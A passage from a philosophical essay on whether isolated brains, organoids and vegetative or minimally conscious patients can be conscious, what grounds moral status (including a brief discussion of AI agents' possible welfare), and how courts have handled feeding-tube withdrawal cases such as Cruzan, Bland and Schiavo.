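In their reply, Bayne, Seth and Massimini say that a marker can indicate something without defining it, as crying is a sign of pain but is not the pain itself. A single number can therefore indicate something with many aspects. They agree that scores from slices and from people are not directly comparable, since the techniques work at different scales, but add that we face a similar difficulty with animals, whose signs of consciousness we also have to judge from our own case.

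The reply deals with the objection about a single number, but only partly with the one about thresholds. Animals behave, so we can check a proposed brain marker against how they learn, avoid injury or respond to painkillers, just as we can find a bird's healthy temperature by seeing which birds fly and feed. We have no such check for an organoid. The problem is smaller for an isolated human hemisphere, which researchers can compare with the other hemisphere and with its own recordings before surgery. It would be smaller still for a patient with Guillain–Barré syndrome, who may later be able to say what he remembers. Measuring the index in such patients while they are completely paralysed, then interviewing them after they recover, would test it in conditions closer to an island's than those of sleep or anaesthesia.

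A high score would not show what the experience was like. Researchers have had some success in decoding what people dream about from their brain activity, but they trained their programs on the same people while awake, which nobody could do with an organoid.

### What the theories predict

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to Φ (phi), a measure of how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Input and output make no difference in themselves, so a completely isolated brain would be conscious to whatever degree its internal connections allowed. The theory allows that a cortex could support experience while its neurons are silent, as long as they are able to fire, but neurons that a drug prevents from firing contribute nothing. On this view, the drug in the pig experiment is stronger evidence against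 consciousness than the flat EEG.

Under the theory, the isolated hemisphere probably has little awareness, because its neurons keep falling silent together during slow waves, which interrupts their effects on one another. But the theory also allows for very faint consciousness, so it may imply a trace of experience in the hemisphere, separate from the child's own, or even in an organoid. It's hard to see how anyone could test for so faint an experience.

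Thompson and Cosmelli's enactive view implies that an isolated brain cannot be conscious unless something else supplies what a body normally would. The table compares the two theories' predictions.

| Case | What researchers have found | Integrated information theory | Enactive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain during severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | EEG close to waking, some memories of experience | Conscious | Can be conscious, since the body is alive |
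| Perfused pig brain | Working cells, no activity across the brain | Little or no consciousness while the drug acts | Unconscious, unless the apparatus amounts to a body |
| Isolated hemisphere | Slow waves like those of deep sleep | Faint consciousness at most | No consciousness of its own |
| Organoid without a body | Waves somewhat like a fetus's | Very faint consciousness at most | Unconscious |

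The theories disagree most clearly about a whole brain kept outside the body with activity like that of waking, which nobody has yet produced. Bayne and colleagues say that evidence of consciousness in such a brain would put pressure on theories that extend the basis of consciousness beyond the brain. Thompson and Cosmelli could reply that the apparatus was a surrogate body, but they define a body as a system that sustains itself and controls its own sensorimotor contact with the world. A brain on a pump that a technician adjusts has no such contact, so if it were conscious, their hypothesis as stated would be false. They could drop the requirement of contact and keep only the regulation of life, but they would then have to say how much of that regulation the brain must do for itself.

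## Whether experience or agency gives moral status

If a brain kept alive by a pump turned out to be conscious, the people running the pump could no longer treat switching it off as morally trivial. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A painting has no moral status, however much its owner loves it, because burning it does not wrong the painting. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this status. Healthy adults can feel, pursue goals and plan for the future, so they have it on every account. The accounts give different answers about beings that have some of these abilities but not others.

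### Four grounds of moral status

On the most inclusive view based on experience, any experience is enough for moral status, even one as neutral as seeing a grey wall. A narrower view requires sentience, which philosophers usually define as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, because only a creature with such experiences can be better or worse off. Others think that agency gives moral status, since other people can help or thwart a being that has goals. On the most demanding view, only persons have full moral status, where a person is a being that knows it lasts through time, makes plans and cares how its life goes. Those who hold this view usually allow that other creatures matter too, but less.

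| Ground of status | Person awake but paralysed | Weather Watchers | Patient with bare experience and no will | Agent with no experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pleasant or unpleasant experience | Yes | Yes | Only if something feels good or bad to her | No |
| Agency | Yes, through mental action | Yes, if thinking on purpose is enough | No | Yes |
| Self-aware planning | Yes, full status | Yes, if they care how their lives go | No full status | Yes, unless such planning requires experience |

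The paralysed person has moral status on all four views, but on the agency view only if mental action counts as agency. If agency required bodily control, a surgical patient would lose her moral status when given the paralysing drug rocuronium and regain it when the drug wore off, which few people would accept.

The Weather Watchers, Strawson's rooted creatures that feel but cannot act outwardly, raise the same problem for a whole species. Suppose a developer wanted to put a roof over their field. Strawson says they take pleasure in the weather, so anyone who thinks sentience matters has a reason to object. Someone who thinks agency matters can object too, if counting the days since the last frost makes a Weather Watcher an agent. If moral status required outward action, the developer would owe them nothing, which is hard to accept.

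Neutral experience is harder to judge. Chalmers imagines conscious beings, which he calls Vulcans, who never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion, and he thinks it would be wrong to kill one for a trivial reason. But his Vulcans have serious aims, so our reluctance to kill them may come from their agency. A better test is a patient who sees only a grey wall, neither likes nor dislikes it, and never tries to do anything. It is hard to say what anyone could do for her sake. That is some reason to prefer the narrower view, although a doctor could never be sure that a real patient's experience was so empty.

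### Agents that feel nothing

Some philosophers argue that agency could give moral status without any experience, and their main example is artificial intelligence. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of agent. The first acts on beliefs, desires and intentions, the second can also endorse or reject its own desires, and the third can judge whether its desires are justified and adopt principles. If satisfying someone's desires makes her life go better even when she doesn't notice, then a machine with desires might have welfare without feeling anything. Long and colleagues say only that this is a realistic possibility, and call it more controversial than the view that consciousness is enough. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with a sense of justice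 and a conception of what makes life good counts as a full member of society. They argue that neither power requires feeling, so a machine with both would be a person, though they think no current system has them. They oppose also requiring feeling, because that would impose a disputed theory of mind on citizens who could reasonably reject it.

One argument for this view is that we can harm the dead. If a woman leaves her house to a charity and her executor sells it and keeps the money, he seems to wrong her, although she will never know. But she once had experiences, and her wishes mattered to her while she lived, so the example gives little support to the claim that someone could harm a being that had never felt anything. The ethicists Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu also point out that it sounds odd to say a man led a good life although he experienced none of it.

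An agent that felt nothing would have no desires to frustrate if Strawson is right that desire is mainly a matter of feeling. It could have many if Roughley is right that desire is not. Even if it had desires, someone could still doubt that frustrating them would be bad for it.

The argument from Rawls avoids this dispute because it concerns who should share in a system of rights and duties. It gives a fair reason to include a reasoning agent in that system even if the agent feels nothing. It gives weaker support for the claim that the agent matters for its own sake, since we might have to keep our agreements with it mainly so that cooperation lasts. Rawls's account would also exclude many severely injured patients from full membership, because he made his two powers necessary for it as well as sufficient.

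### Levy's argument about bare experience

The opposite case, experience without much agency, is a practical problem in hospitals. After Owen's team reported that a woman in a vegetative state could imagine playing tennis, many people assumed that doctors would have to keep such patients alive. Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, disagreed. Their argument goes roughly like this:

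1. A being has a full right to life only if its life as a whole matters to it, and not just its experiences from moment to moment.
2. A life can matter in this way only to someone who thinks of herself as lasting through time, remembers her past, makes plans and prefers her life to go one way rather than another.
3. A patient could have experiences without these abilities.
4. The scan showed at most that the woman had experiences and could use some information to follow an instruction.
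5. Therefore, the scan did not show that she had a full right to life.

Levy and Savulescu define a right to life as a right that important goods can outweigh but trivial ones cannot, however many there are. They distinguish experience from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, planning and controlling action. In their view, being a person requires a sophisticated kind of access that lasts long enough to connect one's thoughts over time.

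Levy and Savulescu think a patient with bare experience still matters morally, so doctors should protect her from pain with painkillers and perhaps give her sedatives or antidepressants. But they compare her with most animals, which we may not hurt without a good reason but have little reason to keep alive. Great apes and perhaps whales and dolphins may be exceptions, since some of them pass tests of self-recognition. Levy and Savulescu would still keep a patient alive if she had good prospects of recovering the abilities of a person.

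Levy later applied the argument to Klein's suggestion that these patients have only a faint awareness, like people with akinetic mutism. In *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, he allows that such patients might feel pain or pleasure when something prompts them, which would give them some moral status, but he denies that it would give them a serious interest in continuing to live.

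Step 4 was reasonable in 2009, when the tennis scan was the main evidence. Levy and Savulescu wanted a way to communicate with patients that could reveal their hopes and fears about the future, but added that a patient who failed to communicate might still have them. The young man who answered questions in 2010 had to use his memory, and Scott Routley had kept learning after his injury. Neither man told anyone his plans, but both could do much more than experience one moment after another. The argument no longer gives much reason to doubt that such patients have a right to life.

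### Replies on behalf of the patient

In *A Case for Increased Caution in End of Life Decisions*, Hohwy and Reutens (2009) argue against step 2 with the case of H.M., who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery for epilepsy. He remembered most of his earlier life but could hold on to new events for only a couple of minutes, so he could not carry out a long-term plan. Nobody thinks he lacked a right to life. Hohwy and Reutens then imagine a vegetative patient who is like H.M. but whose memory lasts for an even shorter time, and they find it implausible that her rights depend on how many minutes her memory lasts.

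Levy and Savulescu could answer that H.M. knew who he was, remembered his childhood and cared what became of him. He had much of what their view requires, so he was not a case of bare experience. The lack of a sharp boundary also doesn't mean that a few minutes are no different from a few seconds. But Hohwy and Reutens show that nobody can say how much planning or memory is enough. They add that nobody can yet tell from a scan which kind of consciousness a patient has, or whether bare experience ever occurs without access. They conclude that doctors should be more cautious about ending a patient's life if there is even a small chance that she resembles someone with locked-in syndrome. That seems right whatever one thinks of H.M., since a mistake would mean killing a person.

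Newborn babies are a harder case for the demanding view. They do not make plans or think about their lives as a whole, yet most people think killing a baby is as bad as killing an adult. A defender can appeal to the future the baby will have. That reply also applies to patients who are likely to recover, but not to those who are permanently injured. A few philosophers accept that newborns lack a full right to life, but most people would take that as a reason to reject the view.

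The philosopher Joshua Shepherd bases his reply on the well-being of minimally conscious patients. He argues that a life can go well or badly for someone only if she has experiences, and that many of these patients have a range of good and bad ones. This gives carers a reason to improve a patient's life and, if it contains enough that is good, a reason not to end it. Neither reason depends on her being able to plan for the future. Levy and Savulescu would accept the first reason, since they think her experiences matter morally. They would reject the second because they think that a being without a sense of its future has no interest in continuing to live. But if an afternoon in the sun is good for her today, it is not obvious that losing tomorrow's can be bad for her only if she can look forward to it.

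Experience may also be a reason not to prolong a life. Kahane and Savulescu argue that if a patient is conscious, we may have stronger reasons to let her die than if she were not, especially if she still understands a good deal. A woman who knows that nobody can hear her may suffer terribly from years of isolation. Mackenzie Graham, the ethicist who wrote about Routley, replies in *A fate worse than death?* that the usual theories of well-being do not clearly imply that such patients would be better off dead, and that some may have a passable quality of life. The favourable ratings that locked-in people give their own lives offer Graham only limited support, because those people can talk to their families and choose how to spend the day. The patients' own answers, where they can give them, would be better evidence than either argument.

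### How lay people decide

Relatives often have to make these decisions, and psychologists have studied what influences lay people's choices. In *Mind perception and willingness to withdraw life support* (2016), Rudski, Herbsman and colleagues asked 279 lay people about hypothetical patients who were in a vegetative state, were minimally conscious or had ALS. Participants estimated how much each patient could plan and act (agency) and how much each could feel (experience), then said whether they would maintain or end life support. They were most willing to end it for the vegetative patient, then the patient with ALS, then the minimally conscious patient. Perceived agency predicted the decision to continue life support, but perceived experience did not significantly predict it.

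The result does not establish that even the participants gave agency more weight than experience, because the researchers measured what participants thought of each patient's mind and did not vary agency and experience separately. The ALS patient's place in the results is also puzzling, since ALS usually leaves the ability to plan largely intact. If perceived agency protected patients, that patient should have fared best. Participants may have taken agency to mean being able to move, or asked themselves what they would want in the same condition.

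A larger study, *To Live or Not to Live?* (2026), casts doubt on the contrast between agency and experience. In three experiments, its 815 participants each read one of three descriptions of a patient, rated the patient's mind and decided about treatment. Those who thought the patient had more agency or more experience were less willing to withdraw treatment, and the link was slightly stronger for experience. But ratings of agency and experience had correlations between 0.90 and 0.92, and a statistical analysis of such closely related measures can easily credit one with an effect that belongs to both. The participants were mostly American and were thinking about imaginary patients. One of the descriptions also said that tests suggested the patient could feel and hear loved ones, which does not fit well with a vegetative state.

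Small changes in wording can affect such answers. Kurt Gray and colleagues reported in 2011 that people attribute less of a mind to a vegetative patient than to a dead person. Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd (2015) repeated the test with clearer questions, and the difference disappeared. Even a perfect survey would measure only what people believe about moral status, and those beliefs might be mistaken.

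### Feeding tubes in court

Judges have had to decide when doctors may stop feeding a patient who cannot speak for herself. They have asked what she would have wanted and whether treatment benefits her. Her awareness matters more to the second question.

The best-known American decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983. According to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Nancy Cruzan*, she breathed normally, received food through a tube and might have lived for another thirty years. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her, and it refused without a court's approval. The Court assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse life-saving food and water, but reasoned that someone in Cruzan's condition could not make an informed and voluntary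 choice to use it. By five votes to four, it allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of what she had wanted.

O'Connor (1990), in *Cruzan by Cruzan v. Director Missouri Department of Health*, agreed with the majority but wrote separately. She treated tube feeding like any other medical treatment and suggested that states might have to respect the decisions of someone the patient had chosen to speak for her. Former colleagues of Cruzan's then came forward with memories of what she had said. A Missouri judge accepted their evidence, and Cruzan died in December 1990, twelve days after the feeding stopped. She could not decide for herself because she lacked awareness, but the judge based the ruling on the evidence of her wishes.

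Tony Bland was 18 when a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in England in 1989 starved his brain of oxygen and left him in a vegetative state. He had never said what he would want. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered whether treatment was in his best interests and concluded that it did him no good because he had no awareness and no prospect of regaining any. His doctors therefore had no duty to continue treatment, which the judges said included tube feeding. Costain, in *How Do You Know?*, considers the distinction between active and passive euthanasia the important point. The doctors could lawfully let Bland die by stopping the feeding, but a lethal injection would still have been murder. One of the judges, Lord Browne-Wilkinson, admitted that he found the difference difficult to justify morally.

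The reasoning in Bland's case fits the views on which nothing can be good or bad for a being without experience. It would not apply to a patient with bare experience. Levy and Savulescu might still allow such a patient to die, but how the patient died would matter a great deal. Hohwy and Reutens point out that only a patient who can feel thirst needs protection from it while dying.

The dispute over Terri Schiavo involved both questions. She collapsed at her home in Florida in 1990 when her heart stopped, and doctors diagnosed a vegetative state. In 1998 her husband asked a court for permission to stop her feeding, and in 2000 a judge found clear and convincing evidence, based on remarks she had made, that she would have wanted this. Her parents denied that she would have wanted it and that she was unaware. They released videos in which she seemed to smile at her mother and follow a balloon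 with her eyes. The court heard from five doctors. Three, including the one the court had appointed, said she was vegetative, and the two her parents had chosen said she was not.

Doctors stopped the feeding three times. They resumed it once on a judge's order and once under a Florida law passed for her case, which the state's supreme court later struck down. In March 2005 Congress passed a law allowing federal courts to consider the case, but the courts declined to intervene. She died at the end of that month. The autopsy found that her brain weighed about half what it should have and that damage to the visual areas would have left her blind, so she could not have been watching the balloon. The medical examiner said the damage was consistent with a vegetative state, but no autopsy can show directly whether someone had experiences.

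France had a similar dispute. *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making* describes the case of Vincent Lambert, whose parents went to court to oppose his doctors' wish to stop treatment. He died in 2019 after more than ten years in a vegetative state.

### Losing awareness and losing the power to refuse

A person can lose consciousness, the capacity to make a medical decision, or the means of expressing one. Bland had lost all three, but these losses do not always go together. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be able to refuse treatment by blinking. A surgical patient who wakes up paralysed may know exactly what she wants but be unable to tell anyone. Many minimally conscious patients have experiences but do not understand their situation well enough to choose.

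In 2011 an English court considered the case of a woman known as M, who had brain damage from encephalitis she had suffered at the age of 43. Doctors thought at first that she was vegetative, but tests almost four years later showed that she was minimally conscious. She had often told her family that she would not want to live like this, but had not put it in writing. Her carers testified that she wept at certain songs and found some care painful, but relaxed during hand massages and seemed to enjoy the garden. The judge refused to let her feeding be stopped. He gave a lot of weight to her good experiences and little to her past remarks, though he said that a valid written refusal would have settled the matter.

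The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have objected. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying the sun, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's life good as a whole. In his example, a woman named Margo has severe dementia and is happy, but while competent she had decided that she did not want to live on in that state. Dworkin thought we should respect her decision. Relatives often reason in a similar way. In *Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state*, a man says the patient would have been very distressed to know how long she would live in her condition, although she is not distressed now.

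Seana Shiffrin replied to Dworkin with the reverse case, in which someone asked to be kept alive no matter what and is now in agony. It would be cruel to hold a patient to a wish she no longer understands. Shepherd agrees, and concludes that neither past wishes nor present well-being should always take priority. He would give more weight to better-informed wishes. This seems the fairest answer to M's case, and it would have required the judge to take her remarks more seriously than he did. In 2016 another English judge allowed doctors to stop feeding Paul Briggs, a minimally conscious police officer, because he was satisfied that Briggs would have wanted it.

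People seem to apply a stricter standard to withdrawing treatment from others than from themselves. The Norwegian researchers who described Lambert's case also report a study of European health professionals, in which 28 per cent agreed with withdrawing treatment from minimally conscious patients but 67 per cent would not want to be kept alive in that state. This makes sense if they think a person may refuse treatment for herself that others should not refuse for her. It also suggests that many would want their own earlier wishes to count.

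A patient who can answer questions in a scanner might be able to refuse treatment himself, but awareness alone is not enough, according to Nautilus. Doctors judge decision-making capacity separately for each decision, and demand more of the patient when the consequences are more serious. Routley's answer that he was not in pain could reasonably guide which drugs he received. Before accepting a refusal of feeding, doctors would need to establish through slow yes-or-no questions that he understood what would happen, had his own reasons and answered consistently. The German patient who learned to spell avoided part of this difficulty by consenting to his surgery in advance, but his disease had given him years of warning, which people injured in a crash do not have.
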